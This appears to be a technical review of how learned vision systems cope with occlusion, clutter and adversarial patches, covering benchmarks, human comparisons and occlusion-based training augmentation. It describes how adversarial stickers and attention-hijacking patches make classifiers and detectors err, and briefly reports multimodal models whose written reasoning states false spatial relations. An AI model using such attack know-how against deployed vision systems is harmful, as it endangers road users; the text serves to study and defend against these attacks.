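# Robustness of learned vision systems to occlusion, clutter and adversarial patches

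## What occlusion, clutter and adversarial occluders do to a vision system

A learned vision system is a program, now almost always a neural network, that engineers train on many example images to name, locate or measure the objects in new ones. Driver-assistance systems, robots and surveillance cameras depend on such programs. In use, objects are often partly hidden or in front of a busy background, and sometimes a person has tampered with the objects themselves. A system is robust to such a disturbance to the extent that its answers stay correct despite it.

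Occlusion occurs when something hides part of the object of interest from the camera, as when a branch hangs across half of a stop sign. In diffuse occlusion, many small pieces, such as leaves or the parts of a fence, hide the object, which shows through the gaps. Clutter is background content and other objects that compete with the object of interest for the model's response, such as a shopfront full of lettering and reflections behind the sign. An adversarial occluder is anything that a person places over or near an object to make the model err. An adversarial patch is an adversarial occluder that fills only a small region and whose pixels may take any value, such as a printed square with a computer-optimised pattern stuck on the sign. An adversarial texture is an optimised pattern that covers most of an object's surface, such as one printed on a coat.

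Occlusion, such as a branch in front of a sign, removes evidence, while clutter, such as a shopfront near the sign, adds irrelevant evidence. An adversarial sticker also hides a little of the sign, but it causes errors by adding evidence that its maker chose to mislead the system. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### What the system outputs

A classifier takes a whole image and computes one score for each class on a fixed list. It converts the scores to probabilities that sum to one and always outputs the most probable class, even if the image contains several objects or none from the listed classes.

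A detector answers the question "What objects are where?" (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2019, *Object Detection in 20 Years*). It outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Single-stage detectors compute boxes and classes in one pass, while two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify each one. Both can make more kinds of error than a classifier. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph in which a standard network missed a partly hidden motorbike and reported a nonexistent bus in the background. Attackers try to cause both kinds of error. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it report a false one.

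A pose estimator measures where an object is in space and which way it faces. In the notation of *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), the output is a matrix **P** = [**R** | **t**], where **R** is a rotation and **t** a shift from the object's own coordinates to the camera's. Each is specified by three numbers, hence "6D". Many estimators work from correspondences, which are pairs of an image point and a point on a model of the object that the estimator takes to be the same physical point. A branch in front of a sign removes some correspondences and can introduce false ones, so the estimated pose may be tilted by a few degrees or face the wrong way altogether. The benchmark includes only poses of objects with at least 10% of their projected surface visible, so its scores do not cover heavier occlusion.

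### How local evidence becomes one answer

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, so each unit depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer below. The region of the image that a unit depends on is its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 7 × 7 in the third. Near the top, the network has to merge the outputs of many such units into a single set of scores.

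Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a convolutional network whose merging step a reader can follow by hand. They restricted the receptive field to a small window, computed the evidence $e_c(w_i)$ that each window $w_i$ gives for class $c$, and took the plain average over all $N$ windows:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_c(w_i)$$

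The network's output does not depend on how the windows are arranged. Even so, with windows of 33 × 33 pixels, it ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With windows of 17 × 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, matching AlexNet, the convolutional network that revived the field in 2012.

The averaging formula makes the three disturbances easy to compare. In an invented example, 100 windows cover the photograph. Twenty of them fall on the stop sign, and each gives 5 points to "stop sign" and none to any other class. A shopfront fills another 60 windows, each of which gives 1 point to "shop".

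| Scene | "stop sign" | "shop" | "speed limit" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sign, plain sky behind | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | stop sign |
| Branch over half the sign | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | stop sign |
| Whole sign, shopfront behind | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | stop sign |
| Branch and shopfront together | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | shop |
| Grey sticker over 4 windows of the sign | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | stop sign |
| Adversarial sticker over the same 4 windows, 30 points each | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | speed limit |

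The branch and the shopfront are each harmless alone, but the branch uses up the margin that protected the answer from the shopfront. The two stickers hide the same part of the sign, so the difference between them comes entirely from the 30 points. That is six times what a window of real sign supplies, and a plain average doesn't limit how much one window can contribute. The effect in the shopfront row also occurs in practice. Brendel and Bethge's network and VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, both misclassified a photograph of a miniskirt as "book jacket" because of its prominent lettering.

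Ordinary networks do not simply average the evidence from separate parts of an image. Brendel and Bethge tested how close they come to doing so by masking squares of an image one at a time and then all together. If a network only averaged, the evidence lost by masking all the squares together would equal the sum of the losses from masking each one alone. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more, so the table describes the older networks better than the newer ones.

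Vision transformers merge evidence differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into squares, turned each square into a vector (a token) with a note of its position, and added one extra token whose final state gives the class. In every self-attention layer, each token $i$ gathers a weighted average over all tokens $j$:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

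Here $q$ (the query), $k$ (the key) and $v$ (the value) are vectors of length $d$ that the layer computes from the tokens. The attention weights can link any two squares from the first layer on, whereas a convolution combines only neighbouring ones. In principle this helps with recognising the half-hidden sign, because the weights can shift from the leaves to whatever part of the sign is still visible.

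The same freedom makes the model vulnerable to attack. For each query, the attention weights sum to one and grow exponentially with the product of query and key, so a square whose key has a large product with every query takes nearly all the weight. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) describes patches optimised to do this. Patches covering 0.5% of the input, about one 16-pixel square in an image 224 pixels wide, reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% in the worst case.

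### From templates to the adversarial patch

The earliest object finders compared a stored picture, or template, with each position in a photograph. By the early 1970s researchers had divided the template into rigid pieces joined by imaginary springs, so that a match balanced how well each piece fit against how far the springs stretched. Viola and Jones built a real-time face detector on simple hand-made features in 2001, and the deformable part model of 2008 found a car by finding its windows, body and wheels. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) places the turning point in 2014 with R-CNN, which ran a convolutional network on candidate regions and, by Zou and colleagues' figures, raised mean average precision on a standard test from 33.7% to 58.5%. Learned features were more accurate, but researchers had already shown in 2013 that pixel changes too small for a person to notice could change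 a classifier's answer. Physical attacks followed, using spectacle frames in 2016. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers by putting black and white stickers on a real stop sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that detectors withstood such attacks, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to YOLO, a single-stage detector. At the end of 2017, Brown, Mané and colleagues presented a printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch* that worked in scenes its makers had never seen.

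Brown and colleagues demonstrated their patch with a banana on a table. VGG-16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the fruit. They believed the classification task was the cause. Each training image has one label even if it shows several things, so a network learns to pick out the most salient item, and a patch can be far more salient than any real object. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster at the same sizes. It worked much less well than the patch, which fits their explanation. They also expected a detector, which labels objects separately, to find an extra toaster without affecting its other detections, but this has not held in general. The patches in *Give Me Your Attention* cut the mean average precision of DETR, a transformer-based detector, to less than 3%, so single labels cannot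 be the whole explanation.

### Average case and worst case

Write $x \oplus o$ for the photograph $x$ with the occluder $o$ placed in it, $y$ for the right answer, $f$ for the classifier, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the bracket is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy under random occlusion is an expectation over occluders:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P}\; \mathbf{1}[f(x \oplus o) = y]$$

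The distribution $P$ states how often each occluder turns up. Accuracy under a chosen occluder has a minimum in its place:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \min_{o \in O}\; \mathbf{1}[f(x \oplus o) = y]$$

The set $O$ contains every occluder available to the attacker. For a given photograph, the minimum over $O$ is 1 only if the system answers correctly with every one of them. If one occluder among billions causes an error, the minimum falls to 0 but the average barely changes. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) compares the same two quantities as losses, so its worst case is a supremum.

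As long as $P$ draws only from $O$, the worst case cannot exceed the average. A universal patch like the toaster sticker falls between the two, since the attacker must use the same pattern on every photograph. The gap between the worst case and the average has to be measured. For small changes spread over all pixels, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) starts from the observation that this gap is wide, with the same classifiers fairly robust to random noise but vulnerable to noise that someone has chosen.

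Average and worst-case accuracy also have to be measured differently. A few hundred or thousand random draws estimate an average well but reveal little about a minimum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Testing every occluder is impossible, since a patch of 50 × 50 colour pixels has about 10^18,000 possible patterns. Testers therefore use optimisation to search for a bad occluder. The result is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because a better search may find a lower value. Only a proof that covers every occluder in $O$ can rule out a lower value.

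Choosing $P$ for the average is difficult. Kortylewski and colleagues point out that occluders vary so much in shape, appearance and position that no finite training set can represent them all. A model that is robust to random grey squares may still fail when branches occlude the object.

Robey and colleagues argue that training against the strict worst case is too conservative and reduces ordinary accuracy. They propose requiring a right answer on all but a small share ρ of the possible disturbances. This is reasonable for branches and snow, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who will search until they find a disturbance in the ignored share. Carlini and colleagues see a use for the strict worst case even where there is no attacker, because a system that a determined adversary cannot make fail is unlikely to fail by chance.

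### What the attacker may do, and how to score the result

Researchers have to define the set $O$ with a threat model: what the attacker may change, how much of it, to what end, and with what knowledge. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could refute a claim of robustness. Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who can reach the road sign but cannot control the car or the scenery behind the sign. Their attack was targeted, so it succeeded only if the classifier output one particular wrong class, such as "Speed Limit 45", whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

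Researchers usually divide attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker has at most limited information, such as the answers to some queries. Eykholt and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker, partly because an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image.

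Many published results depend on whether the attack was adaptive. In a non-adaptive attack, the tester optimises a sticker against the undefended model and then tries it on the model with the defence added. An adaptive attack is designed to get past a defence the attacker knows about. For example, if the defence smooths out any region with harsh contrast between pixels, an attacker who knows this can require a smooth pattern from the start. Zheng and colleagues found that doing so gets past one well-known filter of this type more easily. Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility".

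Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unattacked images. It shows whether a defence against adversarial patches makes the system worse on ordinary images. Detectors are usually measured by AP@0.5, the average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.5. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.5. A box of the right size shifted left by a third of its width just passes. The tester ranks all boxes from most to least confident and, at each step down the list, records the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real objects found so far (recall). AP is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, so a detector scores 100% if it finds every object before the first false box in the list.

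The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its aim. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers reached 100% on photographs taken in the laboratory and 84.8% on video frames from a moving car. Some researchers count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Others count all images, which includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The rate also depends on the aim, since targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. For example, a patch that hides 90% of pedestrians while covering a quarter of each body is not necessarily stronger than a badge-sized one that hides 40%.

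## Measuring how well a model copes with occlusion

To measure a classifier's robustness to occlusion, researchers choose a kind of occluder, sort the test images by how much of the object it hides, and report accuracy at each level. They also need a baseline, usually people's accuracy on the same images. These choices can change which model looks best.

### Choosing and grading the occluders

Real occluders are things that were between the camera and the object when the image was taken. They are the ones that matter in use, but someone has to estimate how much of the object they hide. Synthetic occluders are shapes or objects that a program pastes onto a clean image. They are easy to produce, and the program can record exactly which pixels they cover.

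A label such as "50% occluded" can refer to the object, the box around it or the whole image. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), a paper on estimating which way an object faces, used the box. In one test, a black rectangle covered between 0% and 80% of the box, in steps of 10 percentage points. The share of estimates within 30 degrees of the truth fell slowly at first, from 79.8% with no coverage to 74.8% at 40% and 70.8% at 50%. It then fell steeply, to 44.0% at 70% coverage and 20.4% at 80%. A benchmark that grouped everything above 50% into a single level would average over this steep drop, and its score would depend heavily on how many images were only just above 50%.

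The levels also have to reach the point where models fail. Fauzan (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested five small vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, in fog. Fog veils the whole scene rather than occluding part of it, but the problem of choosing levels is the same. Accuracy collapsed at a visibility of around 12 to 16 metres. The five fog grades in ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted images, correspond to 55 to 110 metres and left accuracy within 5 points of its value on clean images, so a test using only those grades would have missed the collapse. Four of the five models also stayed confident after their accuracy had fallen to chance, so recording confidence is useful too.

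Two objects with the same fraction hidden can differ in difficulty. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) uses one set of images where the visible part of the object is a single piece and another where the occluder splits it into several, and treats the second set as harder.

### Why a lower score need not be a fault

Suppose a test has two equally common classes, cats and tigers, and 30% of the heavily occluded images show only a bit of plain fur that could belong to either. No observer can do better than guess on those images, and half the guesses will be right, so the best attainable accuracy is 70% + 15% = 85%. A model whose accuracy drops from 100% on unoccluded images to 85% on heavily occluded ones has therefore made no avoidable mistakes.

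Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, call a model robust if its accuracy does not fall much faster than the best achievable accuracy as occlusion increases. The relevant measure is the shortfall $A^*(\ell) - A(\ell)$, where $A(\ell)$ is the model's accuracy at occlusion level $\ell$ and $A^*(\ell)$ is the best accuracy any observer could achieve from the same images. Nobody knows $A^*$, so researchers estimate it with human accuracy.

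Human accuracy is a lower bound on $A^*$. If people can recognise an object from what is visible, the information must be in the image, but a better observer might extract more. A model that scores clearly below people therefore has room to improve, and one that matches them may also have room.

### The IRUO benchmark

Kassaw and colleagues built Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) from a collection of videos in which annotators had already outlined the objects and graded their occlusion. The grades are level 0 for no occlusion, level 1 for up to half of the object hidden, and level 2 for more than half. They cropped out individual objects to get about 88,000 images in 23 classes, mostly animals, with 61,400 images for training and 26,400 for testing. They split the collection by video, so no individual object appears in both the training and test images.

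Kassaw and colleagues compared 14 combinations of network and training method. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on unoccluded IRUO images only. The scores therefore measure how well knowledge of whole objects carries over to partly hidden ones, not what a network could achieve after training on occluded images.

For the human comparison, Kassaw and colleagues used 552 test images, with eight per class at each level, and left out small and blurred crops. Twenty people each labelled 200 of these, so about seven people saw each image. A program led them from broad categories to specific classes so that they did not have to remember 23 labels. The human score is the share of viewers who labelled an image correctly, averaged over all images. The researchers removed the two people who did worst relative to others who had seen the same images. This raises the human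 score, which is reasonable for estimating the best attainable accuracy but would be misleading for describing how well a typical person does.

The table gives accuracies on this subset for most of the combinations. Swin-B, DeiT-B and ViT-B are vision transformers. The other networks are convolutional, except CompositionalNet, which is built on a convolutional network. Mixup and CutMix are training methods that combine two images into one. "Retained" is accuracy at level 2 divided by accuracy at level 0. The last column gives the same ratio for real occluders in the full test set, calculated from the published accuracies.

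| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Retained | Retained, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84% | – |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 82% | 67% |
| Swin-B | 91.8% | 82.6% | 74.4% | 81% | 67% |
| DeiT-B with CutMix | 88.6% | 83.2% | 73.4% | 83% | 66% |
| DeiT-B | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 86% | 67% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 78% | 61% |
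| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 91% | 60% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 77% | 59% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 73% | 57% |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 65% | 48% |

The best model, Swin-B with Mixup, was less than 1 point behind people on whole objects, 2.5 points behind at level 1 and 2.8 points behind at level 2. Each level has only 184 images, so an accuracy of 77% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 184} \approx 0.031$, or about 3 points. Some of this error cancels out because people and models saw the same images, but a gap of 2.8 points is only about five images. The data are consistent with a small human advantage or none.

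To check whether people had lost points only because some labels were so specific, Kassaw and colleagues rescored everything with related classes merged, for example counting parrots and poultry as birds. The gap between people and the best model hardly changed.

CompositionalNet did worst under occlusion, although it was the only network in the comparison designed to handle it. It matches the visible parts of an object to learned arrangements of parts. Kortylewski and colleagues had found that it beat ordinary convolutional networks on occluded vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that their result was different because IRUO covers a wider range of classes and scenes.

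In general, the networks that did best on whole objects also did best on occluded ones. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of them has a special advantage under occlusion, and that raising ordinary accuracy is one way to raise accuracy on occluded images. They add that this pattern may not hold everywhere, and it does not hold for object orientation. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, the paper's own method was the most accurate on unoccluded objects, at 79.8% against 76.5% for another method, OriAny.V2. When 60–80% of the object was hidden, OriAny.V2 was more accurate, at 70.6% against 63.0%. OriAny.V2 was trained on images that overlap with the test collection, which may have helped it.

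### What a retention score can hide

Retention discounts how good a model was to begin with, so a model can have high retention and still recognise few occluded objects. A classifier that ignored the image and always answered "cat" would retain 100% of its accuracy, as long as cats were equally common at each occlusion level. ViT-B has the highest retention in the table. It kept 0.614 / 0.674 = 91% of its accuracy, against 82% for Swin-B with Mixup and 84% for people. But it recognised only 61.4% of heavily occluded objects, while Swin-B with Mixup recognised 77.2% and is therefore the better choice for use on occluded objects.

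ViT-B's ratio is also unreliable. Sampling errors at the two levels give it a standard error of about 7 points, so it is not clearly above the others. The ratio is high because ViT-B did unusually badly on the 184 whole objects. It scored 80.0% on the level 0 images in the full test set, nearly 13 points more, while every other network's scores on the two sets differed by less than 5 points. On the full test set, ViT-B's ratio was 60%, lower than any other transformer's.

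All the networks retained less of their accuracy on the full test set. Swin-B with Mixup lost 17 points between levels 0 and 2 on the human subset, but 30 points on the full set, from 89.4% to 59.7%. The full set includes the small and blurred crops and is not balanced across classes. If occluded objects are also more often small or blurred, occlusion does not account for all of the larger fall. These effects are hard to separate in real photographs, whereas a synthetic occluder can be added without changing the rest of the image.

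The most informative report gives accuracy at every level of occlusion, alongside the human score and the number of images. Readers can use these figures to calculate any ratio, but cannot work out the accuracies if the report gives only a ratio.

### Do synthetic occluders give the same answer as real ones?

Kassaw and colleagues pasted five kinds of occluder onto the unoccluded images: white boxes, black boxes, boxes of random noise, boxes with a zebra-stripe texture, and cut-out objects from another collection. They then ranked the 14 combinations by accuracy for each kind and for real occluders, and used the Friedman test to check whether the rankings agreed. The test treats the $n = 6$ kinds of occluder as judges who each rank $k = 14$ models. If $\bar r_j$ is the average rank of model $j$, the statistic is

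$$Q = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar r_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

If the judges ranked at random, all the average ranks would be close to 7.5 and $Q$ would be small, whereas perfect agreement would give a $Q$ of 78. Kassaw and colleagues found a $Q$ of 71.0 at level 1 and 65.5 at level 2, far above the 22.4 needed to reject random ranking at the 5% threshold. They conclude that synthetic occluders are a reasonable substitute for real ones when comparing models, at least where the differences between them are large.

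The test supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it can reject random ranking even when one kind of occluder ranks the models in the reverse order of all the others. If the five synthetic kinds had given identical rankings and the real occluders had given exactly the reverse, $Q$ would still have been 34.7. Comparing the published ranks directly is more useful. The rank correlation between real occluders and black boxes is about 0.87 at level 1 and 0.95 at level 2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between real occluders and zebra-stripe boxes, it is only about 0.63 at level 2. Black boxes were therefore a good substitute for real occluders on these models, but striped boxes were not.

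Even with plain boxes, synthetic tests badly misranked ViT-B, which came 8th and 11th on real occluders at the two levels but last on every synthetic kind at both. Its accuracy at level 1 was 65.9% with real occluders and 36.7% with black boxes. For most other networks, synthetic occluders were easier than real ones. Swin-B with Mixup, for example, scored 78.9% with black boxes at level 2 and 59.7% with real occluders. A ranking from synthetic tests can thus be roughly right while the accuracies are off by 20 points or more, so those accuracies should not be used to predict performance in use.

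The colour of the occluder also matters. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew lines across 80 photographs in black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. Their 165 participants saw each occluded image for 150 milliseconds, then decided whether a second, unoccluded image showed the same kind of object. They were right 87.4% of the time with black lines, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours, compared with 93.0% with no lines. Among the three line colours, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant.

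Older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black lines and best with scene colours, so black occluders put them at a particular disadvantage. Most of the transformers showed the same pattern as people, though the effect was small, while Swin behaved like the older networks. In a related test, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, found that ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, was about as robust to coloured lines as transformers were. Whether a network is older or newer may matter more here than whether it uses convolution or attention.

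### Fences, leaves and other diffuse occluders

The small gap between Swin-B and people on IRUO does not hold for every kind of occluder. Kassaw and colleagues measured how diffuse an occluder is by averaging, over all its pixels, the share of neighbouring pixels that are not occluders, so a solid box scores close to zero and a fine mesh scores high. They then compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanted lines that hid the same share of the object, up to 90%.

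At high levels of occlusion, Swin was nearly as accurate as people when the occluder was a solid box, but much less accurate when it was a grid or lines. At the highest level, Kassaw and colleagues put the difference between solid and diffuse occluders at about 9 percent, which is larger than the gap between Swin and people on real occluders. In a second experiment, they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the image with a regular pattern of squares. Squares 8 or 16 pixels wide affected Swin only slightly more than they affected people, but with squares of 4 pixels or less, Swin fell further behind.

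Their explanation is that transformers process an image in patches, which in Swin are typically 4 × 4 pixels. A large square can cover some patches entirely and leave others clean, so the network can ignore the covered ones. A checkerboard of single pixels covers half of every patch. Attention maps from ViT fit this explanation, since attention to the visible parts of the object weakened as the squares shrank. The result for 4-pixel squares fits less well, because squares aligned with the patches would leave half the patches clean. Misalignment or the merging of neighbouring patches in Swin's later layers could explain this result.

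The human data for these experiments are limited, with five people judging 50 images each in each experiment. If those 250 images were spread evenly over three kinds of occluder and four levels, each combination had about 21, which gives a single point a standard error of around 10 percentage points. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but it appears with both grids and slanted lines and again in the second experiment with new images, which is evidence of a weakness. The weakness may be partly fixable. *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, 2025) reports better accuracy under diffuse occlusion after adding learned inputs that filter out the occluder.

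### Other comparisons between models and people

Five years before IRUO, *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reported a very large gap between people and models. The researchers pasted two to four unrelated objects over each of 500 pictures of vehicles, hiding 60–80% of the vehicle in most of them. People identified the occluded vehicles with 93.3% accuracy. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 94.7% on the clean pictures to 62.6% on the occluded ones. The best model, which located parts and checked their arrangement, fell from 92.9% to 67.0%.

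Better networks account for much of the change since then. VGG-16 was 31 points behind people in Zhu and colleagues' test and is still 25 points behind at level 2 on IRUO. The networks that come close to people on IRUO did not exist in 2019. The two tests also differ, since IRUO has real occluders and 23 classes, while the earlier test had pasted occluders and only five kinds of vehicle.

The 93.3% human accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Zhu and colleagues let people type any name, with no time limit, and then assigned the answers to the five vehicle classes. They discarded 5,359 of the 25,000 responses because the answer fitted no class or more than one, whereas the networks had to choose one of the five classes every time. Counting all the discarded responses as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%. That is too harsh, since an answer like "vehicle" is vague rather than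 wrong, but people outperform the best model under either rule.

Results with simple occluders may not carry over to real objects. In the same experiments, Zhu and colleagues tested a network with an added memory that restores incomplete patterns. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% with uniform masks over the object, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% with real objects pasted on top. The researchers suggest that pasted objects, unlike uniform masks, may also activate misleading units in the network.

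*Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models with 27 adults on photographs from 16 everyday categories. Circular masks left between 7% and 100% of each image visible, and people saw it for 200 milliseconds. Several models were more accurate than people on occluded images, at least under this time pressure. Most of them had learned from pairs of images and captions before fine-tuning on ImageNet, but one had learned from images alone, more than 100 million of them. Vision-only models with less training data lost accuracy steeply as occlusion increased.

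Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a model infer the hidden parts, but their comparison cannot separate this from the effect of more data. The large vision-only model also did well, which suggests that more data alone can help a lot. They also acknowledge that the brief display probably kept people from using context. With unlimited time, as in the 2019 test, people might have outperformed the models.

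When models trained with captions made mistakes, they tended to confuse similar things, such as dogs with bears, as people do. Many vision-only models kept answering "clock" or "bottle", apparently because the circular masks resembled those objects. Across all pairs of categories, the two models closest to people agreed with them only about half as much as people agreed with one another. Two systems with equal accuracy may therefore fail on different images, which matters if a person is meant to catch the model's errors.

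### Tests of multimodal models

Recent tests cover general-purpose multimodal models, which answer written questions about an image, and many of these tests ask about the occlusion itself. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 images with synthetic but plausible occluders. Some ask whether an object is partly hidden, and others ask what the whole object looks like or what share of it is hidden. The best of 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 62.2% over the five tasks, compared with 89.6% for people and 35% for guessing. It scored 32.5% on estimating the hidden share, compared with 79.0% for people.

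When models had to choose the right description of the complete object, their average accuracy fell from 57.3% with less than a fifth of the object hidden to 36.8% with two fifths or more hidden. People scored 91.3% on this task, but that is an average over all levels of occlusion, so it does not show how much of the models' accuracy loss was avoidable. The human scores come from three volunteers, who each answered a different set of 500 questions.

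Those models are now more than a year old. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on questions about spatial relations such as occlusion. On its hard set, their accuracy ranged from 60.1% to 96.7% when they answered directly. Writing out their reasoning first did not significantly reduce any model's ability to tell the cases apart, but the reasoning was less dependable than the answers. It sometimes stated a false relation even on hard questions that the model got right when answering directly, at rates ranging from 0.5% of those questions for Gemini 4 Argon to 19.1% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The questions differ from Liu and colleagues', so the higher scores do not measure progress since 2025.

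Specialised images and physical tasks remain difficult for many models. On the occlusion task of *RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark of unusual satellite and aerial images, GPT-4o scored 81.76% and Gemini 3 Flash 80.15%, while many other models scored 60% or less. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tested models that control a robot from camera images and instructions. Success rates generally fell as scene objects hid more of the target, and several models' rates collapsed when the spot where the robot had to place an object was heavily occluded.

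Researchers can also set the human ceiling question by question. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of general visual perception, includes only questions that three people independently answered correctly. Applied to occlusion, this rule would remove images in which too little of the object is visible, so a model's remaining errors would be avoidable. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions with three attempts at each. Su and colleagues also removed questions that models already answered reliably, which makes this score lower than it would be on an ordinary sample of questions that people find easy.

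## Choosing a model and training it on covered images

An engineer who expects accidental occlusion can train on occluded images, choose a network that tolerates missing regions, or repair images before recognition. Training on occluded images is usually the easiest, since a program can make them by altering photographs that already have labels, a technique called augmentation.

### Four ways to cover a training image

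DeVries and Taylor introduced Cutout in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017). Cutout places a blank square on each training image, at a new random position every time the image is used. The label stays the same, so a dog whose head is covered is still labelled "dog", and the network has to learn to use the legs and tail as well. The square's centre can be anywhere in the image, so part of the square may fall outside it. DeVries and Taylor found this critical to good performance, and suggest that the network needs some examples that are mostly visible. They had first tried covering the regions that activated the network most strongly, but random squares worked just as well.

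The best size for the covering square depends on the task. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, a square 16 pixels wide worked best, which covers a quarter of the image. For CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are told apart by finer details, the best width was 8 pixels. Training with these sizes reduced an 18-layer network's error on unoccluded test images from 4.72% to 3.99% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.46% to 21.96% on CIFAR-100.

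*Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) describes Random Erasing, which covers a randomly placed rectangle in half of the training images. The program randomly chooses an area between 2% and 40% of the image and an aspect ratio between 0.3 and 3.3, and tries again if the rectangle does not fit inside the image. It then gives every pixel in the rectangle a random value and keeps the image's label. For a detector, it can also erase part of each object's box, so that the object loses pixels as well as the background. Filling the rectangle with random values worked about as well as using ImageNet's average colour, and both beat plain black or white. *Survey* (2021), a review of such methods, also describes Hide-and-Seek, which divides the image into a grid and blanks each cell with a set probability. The scattered holes resemble diffuse occlusion more closely than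 a single rectangle does.

Blank regions waste part of every training image. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, filled them with a piece of another training image instead. The program draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of image A that will remain. It marks a rectangle with sides $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, copies the same region from image B into it, and mixes the labels in proportion to area:

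$$\tilde y = \lambda\, y_A + (1-\lambda)\, y_B$$

Suppose that A shows a dog, B shows a cat, and the pasted area is 30% of the image. Then $\lambda = 0.7$, and in an image 224 pixels wide the pasted square measures $224\sqrt{0.3} \approx 123$ pixels on each side. The new label is 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat". The training loss is

$$L = -0.7 \ln p_{\text{dog}} - 0.3 \ln p_{\text{cat}}$$

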